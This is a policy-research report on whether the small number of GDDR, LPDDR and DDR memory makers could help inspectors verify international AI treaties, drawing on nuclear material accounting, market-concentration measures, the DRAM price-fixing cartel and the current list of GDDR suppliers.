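# Supplier concentration in GDDR, LPDDR and DDR memory as a basis for monitoring AI treaties

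## Memory types and why a treaty on AI might watch their makers

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the data that a computer, phone or AI chip is working on, and loses it when the power goes off. Few companies make DRAM, so a state that wanted to build AI hardware in secret would probably have to get it from one of them. People who design international agreements on AI have therefore begun to take an interest in these companies. The idea of monitoring suppliers is most developed for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which three firms supply and which sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips. But AI hardware can also use graphics memory (GDDR), the low-power memory in phones (LPDDR) or the ordinary memory in PCs and servers (DDR). Whether inspectors could rely on the makers of those types in the same way depends partly on how the types differ and how far one can replace another.

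### DRAM and its four types

A DRAM chip stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to the capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every row of cells many times a second, which is why engineers call it "dynamic". To fetch data, a memory controller opens one row, copies it into a strip of amplifiers and reads out the required part. The cells are slow, so the chip fetches many bits at once and sends them one after another over each data pin at a much higher rate. The DDR in GDDR, LPDDR and DDR stands for "double data rate", which means that a pin sends data on both the rising and the falling edge of the clock signal.

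All four types store data in cells of this kind. They differ in their interface, meaning the number and speed of the data lines, and in how manufacturers attach the memory to a processor. JEDEC, an industry association of memory makers, chip designers and equipment firms, sets standards for each type's pin layouts, voltages, commands and speed grades. A common standard lets a graphics-card company buy from one maker this year and another the next. It also shows new entrants what to build. Firms sometimes depart from the standards. Micron, an American memory maker, used its own signalling technique to develop a faster variant called GDDR6X, and NVIDIA put this memory in its RTX 30 series of graphics cards (Micron, *The evolution of GDDR*, 2024).

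DDR is the standard memory of PCs and servers. Manufacturers usually mount the chips on plug-in modules, each of which gives the processor a 64-bit data path. The socket and the long wiring on the circuit board limit the speed of each pin, but buyers can add or swap modules to get large capacities cheaply.

LPDDR runs at a lower voltage than DDR and normally has no socket. Phone and laptop makers solder it close to the processor, and the shorter wires carry faster signals for less power. Tom's Hardware's *Intel unveils Crescent Island, an inference-only GPU with Xe3P architecture* notes that each LPDDR5X chip has two independent 16-bit channels, which affects how designers can wire the chips to an AI processor.

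GDDR transfers the most data per pin. Card makers solder the chips around the graphics processor (GPU), and each chip has a 32-bit connection. Two GDDR7 chips can share one connection, which doubles the capacity but not the speed. Micron dates the first GDDR generation to 2000 and GDDR7, the current one, to 2024.

HBM gets its speed from its large number of data lines. The memory maker stacks eight or more DRAM dies and joins them with vertical wires through the silicon. A packaging firm then places the stack next to the processor on a shared base, close enough for one HBM4 stack to have 2,048 data lines. This extra step, called advanced packaging, is difficult, and GDDR and LPDDR do not need it. PC Gamer reports that the GDDR7 for NVIDIA's planned Rubin CPX chip was to sit directly on the circuit board instead of on the processor's package.

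### Bandwidth, and what it would take to replace HBM

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor in a second. For any of the four types it follows from the width of the bus (the number of data lines) and the data rate of each pin:

bandwidth in GB/s = bus width in bits × data rate per pin in Gb/s ÷ 8

A 384-bit GDDR7 bus at 32 Gb/s per pin gives 384 × 32 ÷ 8 = 1,536 GB/s, where dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. The table shows what each memory type needs to reach the same bandwidth.

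| Memory type | Data rate per pin | Data lines for 1,536 GB/s | In parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDDR7 | 32 Gb/s | 384 | 12 chips |
| LPDDR5X | 10.667 Gb/s | 1,152 | 36 chips with two 16-bit channels each |
| DDR5-6400 | 6.4 Gb/s | 1,920 | 30 channels of 64 bits |
| HBM4 | 8 Gb/s | 1,536 | three quarters of one stack |

DDR looks like the least promising substitute because no ordinary server processor has thirty DDR5 channels, but the gap is closing. Intel (2026) has presented a server processor, code-named Diamond Rapids, with 16 memory channels at 12.8 Gb/s per pin. If each channel has the usual 64 data lines, the total is 1,638 GB/s, slightly more than the GDDR7 bus in the example. A server processor does far less arithmetic per second than an AI accelerator, but memory bandwidth would no longer be the obvious reason to rule it out.

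The leading chips that use HBM have far more memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's H200, an older accelerator, reaches about 5 TB/s, according to TechSpot. Each of the company's newer Rubin GPUs has 288 GB of HBM4 and reaches 22 TB/s, according to 3DTested. Matching Rubin with GDDR7 at 32 Gb/s would take 5,500 data lines and about 172 memory chips, far too many to fit around one processor.

How much memory bandwidth matters depends on the task. During inference, when a language model generates text, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token, or word fragment. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each occupies 70 GB. Memory at 1,536 GB/s can deliver that about 22 times a second, so a single conversation gets at most about 22 tokens a second unless the software uses a shortcut. On an H200, the limit is about 70. Training large models also depends on bandwidth,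 and PC Gamer gives this as the reason NVIDIA's main AI chips use HBM.

Some AI work needs less memory bandwidth. Before a model writes its first token, it has to process the user's prompt. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, notes that this stage uses a lot of computation but little memory bandwidth, so expensive HBM is wasted on it. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU* (2026) reports that Intel's engineers compared Llama 2 70B with Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. Kimi K2's weights take up about seven times as much memory, but it reads only about a quarter as many bytes per token. Intel was promoting a product with plenty of slow memory, so it had an interest in presenting the trend this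 way. But the trend follows from how mixture-of-experts models work, and it favours memory that is large and cheap over memory that is fast.

### AI accelerators without HBM

Several companies already sell or plan AI accelerators that use memory other than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has 96 GB of GDDR7 on a 512-bit bus and reaches 1,597 GB/s (NVIDIA, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*, 2025), which works out to about 25 Gb/s per pin. NVIDIA offers the card for inference and fine-tuning in data centres, among other uses. A workstation version with the same 96 GB reaches 1,792 GB/s, and NVIDIA was still directing buyers to sellers of it at the end of October 2026.

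Qualcomm's AI200 card uses LPDDR, the type of memory found in phones. Each card holds 768 GB, and a rack of 56 cards holds 43 TB with a combined bandwidth of 0.414 PB/s, according to Qualcomm's *AI200*. That is about 7.4 TB/s per card, more than an H200. At LPDDR5X speeds, each card would need around 5,500 data lines, a very wide design, so a rival that wanted the same bandwidth would have to do a lot of engineering as well as buy the memory. Qualcomm lists the product as active.

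Intel's entry is the GPU D-Series, developed under the name Crescent Island. The Intel-branded card has 160 GB of LPDDR5X, and other manufacturers may build versions with up to 480 GB, Mohan and Jiang (2026) said at Hot Chips in *Crescent Island*. Intel later put the bandwidth at 1.5 TB/s (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*). The first model, the D270, has a 1,280-bit bus (Killian, 2026, *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*), close to the 1,152 bits in the table. At 9.6 Gb/s per pin, a common LPDDR5X speed, a 1,280-bit bus provides 1,536 GB/s. Intel had begun sending engineering samples to server makers and cloud providers by mid-October (ServerNews, 2026, *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ*). TechSpot expected general availability in 2027.

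Such plans can change quickly. NVIDIA designed the Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of GDDR7 and 2 TB/s of bandwidth, specifically for reading prompts. By March 2026 it had dropped the chip in favour of another design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). The RTX PRO, AI200 and D-Series are all aimed mainly at inference, and nobody trains the largest models on them. That gives a company buying on the open market good reason to choose HBM, but a state that cannot get HBM may find slower hardware good enough.

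### Tracking new chips from the factory

Proposals to verify an AI treaty rely mainly on monitoring hardware. For example, if a treaty capped the computation used to train a model, inspectors would need to know where the capable chips are and how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find, especially as developers get better at spreading one training run over many sites. They describe the chip supply chain as "narrow and amenable to monitoring". Inspectors would first locate the chips, through declarations and visits or by watching the factories, and then keep monitoring them with cameras or with security features on the chips themselves.

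*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of computation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an NVIDIA accelerator, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would apply to quite small clusters. The proposal relies on the concentration of the supply chain to prevent new chips from escaping inspection.

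Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* why that concentration should help. They divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the last task to run into trouble first. Satellites can identify a data centre of about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment, but a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. If inspectors account for every new chip, however, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

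The proposal has three measures for new chips. Inspectors would track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. States would, by default, refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the system. Any factory that inspectors cannot track would have to stop production.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few firms would need watching. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to HBM. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. As of May 2026, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few sites, governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. They consider only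 technical feasibility, not commercial and legal resistance, which would be enormous if governments tried to stop the world's AI chip production.

The reasoning goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Girish Sastry and colleagues, which gives four reasons why governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold a physical chip from a buyer. Officials can count and measure computing power. And a few companies dominate key steps of the supply chain, such as chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication. Koopmanschap and Barten add memory to this list. Memory makers are a second set of companies whose records inspectors can check against those of the processor makers.

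That check works only for chips that use HBM. An accelerator with GDDR or LPDDR on its circuit board needs neither HBM nor the advanced packaging used to attach it, so two of the stages on Koopmanschap and Barten's list no longer apply and only the manufacture of the processor remains. That is still a serious obstacle for a state that buys its processors abroad. But a state that can make tolerable processors at home on older lithography machines has largely overcome it, and memory might then be the only part it still needs from foreign suppliers.

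The amount of hardware required is realistic. NVIDIA rates the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition at 120 trillion single-precision operations a second, so 1,000 cards would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 96 days. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak speed, and these cards have slower links to one another than the chips developers normally use, so a year might be a better estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs, which hold GDDR, outside their analysis, though they expect future training methods to make such hardware more useful to a cheat. If hidden AI hardware can use GDDR, LPDDR or DDR, does the argument from a few suppliers apply to those types too?

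## How monitoring through suppliers works and how to measure concentration

Inspectors monitoring memory makers would try to account for every chip from the factory to a declared use. A secret AI project could then get memory only by leaving a gap in someone's records. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor HBM from fabrication onwards, but it leaves the methods to a future annex. The treaty's rules on AI chips and the long practice of nuclear inspection suggest how a procedure for GDDR, LPDDR and DDR would work.

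### From declaration to investigation

A memory maker would first register its sites. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of this kind for key parts of the chip supply chain. For memory, it would list the fabs, which turn silicon wafers into dies, and the plants that test and package the dies. The maker would then report how many wafers each fab started and how many working dies it produced, by memory type. The draft treaty requires states to update their registers of AI clusters at least every 90 days, and memory makers could follow the same schedule.

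A dishonest maker could leave a fab off the list, understate its wafers or record them under the wrong type. Hiding a whole fab is the least likely, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. Understating wafers is easier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to work out the most it could produce, but a fab that runs at 95% of capacity and declares 90% would stay below that limit. Misstating the type may not be hard either, because a maker can print GDDR and DDR on the same machines by using different masks (the patterned plates used to project a circuit onto the wafer). To check the type, inspectors would have to take wafers from the line and look at the dies.

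Next, inspectors would compare the declaration with records that the maker keeps for its own purposes. At nuclear reactors, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the fuel accounts against the log of the reactor's heat output, which indicates how much new nuclear material the fuel should contain. A memory fab has more detailed logs. Its software tracks each batch of wafers from machine to machine, and its testers store a result for every die. To hide a batch, a maker would have to change all these records and the packaging plant's so that they still agreed.

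Scrap is the weak point because outsiders do not know how many dies on each wafer fail, so a manager could record good dies as failures and send them out with the waste. The draft treaty closes this gap for AI chips by counting a broken or surplus chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and by banning the salvage of its parts without permission. Inspectors could apply the same rule to memory and retest a sample of the rejects. Memory makers would probably resist, because the share of dies that work, known as the yield, is a closely guarded commercial secret. They also sell some dies that miss the full specification to manufacturers of cheaper products, so a rejected die is not always waste.

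Checks at the factory gate would add little. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle leaving certain plants that was big enough to carry a missile. But ten thousand packaged memory chips weigh only a few kilograms and would fit in a car. Cameras and tamper-evident seals on the storerooms would do more. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

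Buyers would then declare what they received. Nuclear inspectors call a mismatch between the amounts sent and received the shipper/receiver difference. If one plant records sending 100 kg of uranium oxide and the next measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg. The buyer's records matter because the seller does not control them. A fab manager who reports a fake sale to a graphics-card company needs someone at that company to falsely confirm the delivery.

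Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a version of this for AI chips in which an auditor picks chips at random and follows each one to its final site through invoices, carrier tracking data, air waybills and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low. Documents can be false and companies can hide who owns them, so on its own the method would work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication. It also leaves out sales through resellers, which are too numerous to follow. Even for AI chips, which are expensive and relatively few, the trail has gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which used public information to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Inspectors with legal powers would do better, but memory is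 much harder to follow. Distributors and module assemblers resell it in small lots, and the marking on a memory chip usually identifies its part number and batch, not the individual chip.

Visiting the buyer helps, but visits can be staged. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were shown dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers after the real ones had left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. To verify memory, inspectors would also have to open some of the buyer's products and count the chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, so an accelerator with GDDR or LPDDR might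 pass for an ordinary graphics card or server part.

The last step is to investigate any gaps. Most will have innocent causes, such as counting mistakes, breakages or a consignment that was on a ship when both sides closed their books. Inspectors would recount the stock, ask for the supporting documents and interview staff. If the maker or its government refused, other states could treat the refusal as a sign of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that nuclear non-proliferation already works this way. The main danger is delay, because a cheat could solder the chips into working hardware before inspectors had ruled out the innocent explanations.

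The strongest sanction in the draft treaty, a halt to production at plants that inspectors cannot track, would be hard to use on ordinary memory. The threat becomes less believable as the number of suppliers falls. World DRAM sales were about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Samsung's share was 38%, so closing its DRAM fabs would remove about $76 billion of sales a quarter, and its rivals could not replace that output quickly. Phone and computer makers would press their governments to reopen the fabs.

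### The balance equation and the smallest detectable loss

Nuclear inspectors bring all these records together in one sum, which they calculate for a defined area and period:

opening stock + output − shipments − scrap − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a memory plant starts the month with 20 million dies. It makes 100 million, ships 85 million, scraps 11 million and has 23 million at the end. That leaves 20 + 100 − 85 − 11 − 23 = 1 million dies unaccounted for.

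Whether a missing million matters depends on how accurately the plant can measure each term. The IAEA distinguishes between items and bulk material. Sealed fuel rods are items, which inspectors can count, so the balance should be zero and any other result needs an explanation. Powders and solutions are bulk material, and their balance is never exactly zero because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Inspectors therefore have to decide whether the gap is too big for measurement error to explain.

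They make that decision statistically. If σ is the standard deviation of the balance when nothing is missing, an alarm set at 1.65σ will go off by mistake about 5% of the time. To set off that alarm 95% of the time, a real loss must be 1.65σ above the alarm level. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3σ. They can lower the alarm level to catch smaller losses, but then they will wrongly accuse more plants.

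For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects the measurement error, σ, to be about 1% of the material handled. A large plant might handle 8,000 kg a year, so with one balance a year, σ is 80 kg and the smallest detectable loss is about 260 kg. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kg, so more than 30 bombs' worth could go missing undetected. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), a press release from the University of Texas at Austin, similarly argues that the agency could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants in time. The project was campaigning against the spread of such plants, but the arithmetic supports its criticism. The IAEA also uses cameras and seals because accounting alone is not enough.

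Memory falls between the two cases. Once a die has passed its test, inspectors can count it as an individual item. Before that, the number of good dies on a wafer is uncertain, which has the same effect as an inaccurate scale. If inspectors can verify the example plant's scrap only to within a standard deviation of 1 million dies, they cannot reliably detect a loss below about 3.3 million a month, so they could easily miss the example's loss of 1 million. If they use the testers' raw logs to cut the error to 100,000 dies, the limit falls to about 330,000. Access to test data would therefore help more than another guard at the gate. The number of AI chips such a loss could supply depends on the type of memory.

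Dividing a year into monthly balances does not make a slow, steady loss easier to detect, as Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains. The best test for such a loss is a single balance over the whole period. In the memory example, independent monthly errors of 1 million dies partly cancel, so the yearly error is only about 3.5 million (the square root of 12, times 1 million). The yearly test can then detect a steady loss of about 950,000 dies a month, compared with 3.3 million for a test of a single month. If the error is a constant bias, for example because the maker always overstates its scrap by the same amount, nothing cancels and the longer period does not help. Monthly balances are still useful for catching a sudden theft and for showing where and when it happened.

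The equation also cannot detect dies that never entered the books. If a maker records neither the production nor the shipment of a million dies, the balance is still zero. Inspectors can catch this only with evidence of output from outside the maker's accounts, such as the inspectors' own wafer counts.

### Why a short list of makers helps

Every stage of this procedure takes inspectors' time and needs the maker's cooperation, so it is easier when there are few makers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. An agency could do something similar at a few dozen memory plants, but not at thousands of electronics factories. With few makers, the agency would also have fewer agreements to negotiate about access and trade secrets, and each one would cover a large part of world supply.

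Monitoring through suppliers works best when it covers every maker. If inspectors have the shipment records of every maker, they know the world's supply. Every honest purchase then matches a declared sale, and a chip found in an undeclared AI cluster must have come from a maker whose batch records they can examine. If one maker is missing, a cheat can buy from it, and a buyer who cannot explain its stock can claim that the chips came from there. CXMT, a fast-growing Chinese maker, had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the example above, the measurement error hid about 3% of a plant's output. Leaving out a maker of CXMT's size would hide several times as much, and the cheat would not need to steal the chips.

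The number of brands is a poor measure of the inspectors' workload. Kingston sells memory modules under its own name but makes no DRAM dies, so including it would overstate the number of sources. Micron is one brand with DRAM fabs in Japan, Taiwan and the United States, so counting it once would understate the number of sites and governments involved. Test and packaging plants, some of which belong to contractors, would also need inspectors. Because a fab can make several types of DRAM, inspectors monitoring only GDDR would still have to track the fab's other wafers.

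### Four ways to measure concentration

Economists' measures of supplier concentration are mostly designed to detect market power, and they do not measure what an inspector needs to know. Counterpoint's estimates for all types of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, as reported by 박, illustrate this. Samsung had 38% of revenue, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% and smaller makers about 3%.

| Measure | Definition | All DRAM, third quarter of 2026 |
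| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of firms | Number of makers, sometimes only those above a minimum size | Four large makers and a few small ones |
| Three-firm share | Combined share of the three largest makers | 88% |
| HHI (Herfindahl-Hirschman index) | Sum of the squares of all market shares in percent | About 2,810 |
| Coverage | Share of world output from makers that inspectors can monitor | 88% with only the three largest inside the treaty, 97% with CXMT as well |

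The HHI ranges from near 0, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. For the four named makers:

38² + 29² + 21² + 9² = 1,444 + 841 + 441 + 81 = 2,807

The small makers would add at most 9 points to the HHI, and CXMT adds 81, less than 3% of the index. If only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron existed, in the same proportions, their shares would be about 43%, 33% and 24%, and the HHI would be about 3,520. American competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so both the actual market and this hypothetical one are in that category. But monitoring the three leaders would cover all of the hypothetical market and only about 90% of the actual one, where a cheat could buy from an unmonitored maker.

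The HHI can even rise when monitoring coverage falls. Three firms with 34%, 33% and 33% of a market give an HHI of 3,334, while four firms with 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% give 3,400. If the smallest of the four is outside the treaty, a tenth of the supply is unmonitored, even though the market looks more concentrated. The HHI depends only on market shares, so it would be the same whether all four firms joined the treaty or none did. The three-firm share has a similar flaw, because it does not distinguish between a remaining 12% that inspectors can monitor and one that they cannot.

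Coverage is the more useful measure. However, a fall from 100% to 90% may weaken monitoring more than a fall from 90% to 80%, because a cheat who needs a thousandth of world output can buy it from an unmonitored maker with 9% of the market about as easily as from one with 50%. Coverage should also be calculated separately for each memory type, since a firm with a large share of all DRAM may make no GDDR.

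Counterpoint measures market share by revenue, but inspectors need shares of chips or bits. In the third quarter, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while bits shipped rose by only about 4%. A maker that sells a lot of expensive HBM has a larger share of revenue than of bits. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to shrink if its rivals ship more of the newest HBM. Coverage measured by revenue would then improve, although CXMT might be making as many chips as before.

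### Whether a few makers could conceal a diversion together

A small group of suppliers is easier to monitor, but it may also find it easier to keep a secret. DRAM makers secretly fixed the prices they charged large computer companies, including Dell, Compaq, IBM and Apple, in a cartel that the European Commission dates from 1 July 1998 to 15 June 2002. According to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), competitors met to agree on prices and then exchanged sales data to check that everyone was keeping to them.

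Four companies pleaded guilty or agreed to do so in the United States. Samsung was fined $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Germany's Infineon $160 million and Japan's Elpida $84 million. By December 2006 prosecutors had also charged 18 individuals, and the fines came to more than $730 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Korean Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006). The executives' prison terms ranged from four to ten months. In 2010 the European Commission fined members of the cartel a further €331 million.

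The cartel came to light through legal pressure and a confession. In June 2002, the month the cartel ended, Micron received a grand jury subpoena for documents. One of its regional sales managers withheld some and altered others, and later served six months of home detention. But Micron itself cooperated and was the first to inform the European Commission, which gave it full immunity. The German broadcaster DW reported that Micron's confession had set off the European investigation. Infineon, Hynix, Samsung, Elpida and NEC then asked for leniency too, and the Commission cut their fines by 18% to 45% for cooperating.

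This history gives reason to doubt that rivals will police one another. Samsung, Micron and Hynix (now SK Hynix), which are still the three largest DRAM makers, all took part in the price-fixing agreement. They kept it going for almost four years while some of the world's largest computer companies paid the inflated prices.

A diversion of chips differs from the price cartel in two ways. A cartel needs most of the big sellers, because an outsider can undercut it, so it is easier to organise when there are few of them. A diversion needs only one seller, and the other makers would earn nothing by protecting it and might win customers if it came to light. Having few suppliers therefore helps a diversion much less than it helps a cartel. Diverted chips must also be missing from somebody's count, unless the maker has falsified its production records as well, whereas the cartel's members shipped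 the chips that they recorded and lied about how they had set the price.

Treaty designers could also copy the leniency rules and promise immunity to the first firm or employee to report a diversion. Baker and colleagues are cautious about how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A few managers who label good dies as scrap would be a much smaller group than the sales staff of several competing companies, and would probably keep the secret better.

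The reply is weakest when a government is behind the diversion. American prosecutors could pressure Korean, Japanese and German firms because those firms wanted to keep selling in the United States. If a maker's own government had ordered it to supply a secret AI project, an employee who confessed would face punishment at home, and foreign immunity would not help much. Competitors abroad could not see inside the fab. Inspectors would then depend on the access that same government had granted and on the records of buyers in other countries.

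## Who makes GDDR

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the GDDR used in today's graphics cards. The same three companies make all HBM, so inspectors who had already negotiated access to their fabs for HBM could add GDDR without dealing with another company. That advantage disappears if a fourth company is selling GDDR. These three are very probably the only makers of GDDR7, though this is a little less certain for older generations. The companies do not publish their shares of the GDDR market or which fabs make it.

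### Makers by generation

| Generation | Introduced | Makers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDDR5 | 2008 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Qimonda, Elpida (part of Micron from 2013) |
| GDDR5X | 2016 | Micron |
| GDDR6 | 2018 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron |
| GDDR6X | 2020 | Micron |
| GDDR7 | 2024 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron |

Micron was the only maker of GDDR5X and GDDR6X. JEDEC published a standard for GDDR5X that other firms could have followed, but Samsung and SK Hynix went straight to GDDR6. GDDR6X uses Micron's own signalling and works only with a memory controller built for it.

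Inspectors could cover all GDDR6X by watching one company, but this would not help them much. A state that designs its own AI chip can choose its memory controller, and it would have little reason to choose a memory with a single supplier when plain GDDR6 or GDDR7 would give it three possible sources.

### How the list shrank

Qimonda, spun off from the German chipmaker Infineon in 2006, supplied the GDDR5 for AMD's Radeon HD 4870, which came out in 2008 and was the first card to use GDDR5. Memory prices collapsed that year, and Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009.

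Elpida, a Japanese DRAM maker, bought Qimonda's graphics memory designs later in 2009 and opened a design centre in Munich, where Qimonda's engineers were. Elpida also ran out of money and sought protection from its creditors in February 2012. Micron completed its purchase of Elpida in July 2013. The deal gave Micron a large fab in Hiroshima and the Munich design team, which by then had worked for four companies in seven years. The team went on to work on GDDR5X and GDDR6X.

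Infineon sold Qimonda's patents to WiLAN, a Canadian patent-licensing company, in 2015. A WiLAN subsidiary licensed a package of DRAM patents to CXMT in 2019. The licence lets CXMT use the inventions without being sued, but it does not supply the circuit layouts and experienced engineers that Elpida obtained, so it did not enable CXMT to make graphics memory.

Both firms left because they went bankrupt in a slump, and an existing large DRAM maker ended up with their graphics business. Another exit of that kind is unlikely while prices are as high as they were in 2026. A maker could still drop GDDR because other memory is more profitable. Micron has already taken a small step in that direction, and if it stopped making GDDR, two Korean companies would supply the whole market.

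### Whether a fourth firm already makes GDDR

CXMT is the obvious candidate to make GDDR because it is the fourth-largest DRAM maker and has a large home market that wants Chinese chips. The best evidence about its products is *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, the draft prospectus it filed in December 2025 for its Shanghai listing. The prospectus lists two product families, DDR and LPDDR, sold as wafers, chips and modules. It defines GDDR in its glossary and includes it in a general classification of DRAM, so the absence of GDDR from CXMT's product list is not an oversight.

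CXMT's accounts agree with this description. In the first half of 2025, LPDDR brought in 69.7% of its main business revenue and DDR 27.8%. The remaining 2.4%, about 371 million yuan, came from other products and services, including making wafers to order for other firms. A small run of another firm's GDDR design could in principle be hidden in this category, but there is no sign of one, and the sum is too small to include production on the scale of the three established makers.

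CXMT's list of research projects at the end of June 2025 covers DDR5, LPDDR4X, LPDDR5X, LPDDR6 and two generations of manufacturing process, but not GDDR. The company compares itself with its rivals in servers, mobile devices and PCs, but not in graphics. It also acknowledges that its product range is narrower than those of the three leaders.

CXMT's prospectus is strong evidence that the company had no commercial GDDR business in mid-2025, because investors can sue over inaccuracies and the stock exchange asks questions. It is weaker evidence about work for the Chinese government. CXMT mentions taking part in several major research projects without naming them, and it identifies its largest customers only by letters. A state that wanted graphics memory for a secret project would be unlikely to let the supplier disclose it.

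It also goes out of date quickly. CXMT's LPDDR6 was still at the research stage in June 2025, but by September 2026 the company had begun mass production, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026). The chips were already in a Xiaomi folding phone. At a similar pace, if CXMT had started on GDDR right after it drew up its list of projects, it could have samples by now, although it would have had less experience to build on than it had with LPDDR.

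The company has plenty of money for such a project. In July 2026 it launched a share offering to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion), according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). CXMT's draft prospectus had allocated the same total, with 7.5 billion yuan for upgrading production lines, 13 billion for upgrading DRAM technology and 9 billion for advanced research. These categories could include graphics memory, but CXMT's newest product is another LPDDR chip.

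Other candidates are smaller. CXMT names three Taiwanese companies, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, as the remaining DRAM makers with some market share. It lists Nanya's DDR5 for servers and PCs as still in development in mid-2025. A firm at that stage is unlikely to have moved on to GDDR7, which needs much faster circuits at the edge of the chip. GDDR6, which dates from 2018, would be easier to make. Mainland China has several other DRAM companies, but CXMT notes that most of them only design chips. Those companies would have to hire another company's fab.

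A new supplier of graphics card memory would be hard to hide, because reviewers regularly take new cards apart and photograph the memory chips, which carry their maker's mark. They would notice within weeks if a fourth firm sold GDDR7 to NVIDIA or AMD. Chinese designers of graphics chips, such as Moore Threads, sell far fewer cards, but they would be the natural first customers for Chinese GDDR6, so their cards are a good place to look for a fourth maker. Equipment built for the Chinese state would not reach reviewers.

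No fourth firm is publicly known to ship or sample GDDR6 or GDDR7. A specialist selling small lots of older graphics memory for industrial equipment could easily go unnoticed. A few thousand such chips would not matter much to a treaty, but a few hundred thousand would, so inspectors should recheck the finding that there are only three suppliers every year, especially in China.

### The three makers' GDDR7 chips

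All three companies make 3 GB GDDR7 chips, the chips that matter most for AI. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 has 32 of them, two on each of its 16 memory connections, for a total of 96 GB. With 2 GB chips, it would have only 64 GB, too little for a 70 GB model.

| Maker | 2 GB chips | 3 GB chips | Top speed reported in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | On sale | In mass production since late 2025 | 42.5 Gb/s |
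| SK Hynix | On sale | On sale | 40 Gb/s, with 48 Gb/s in development |
| Micron | Reportedly discontinued in September 2026 | In mass production since spring 2026 | 36 Gb/s |

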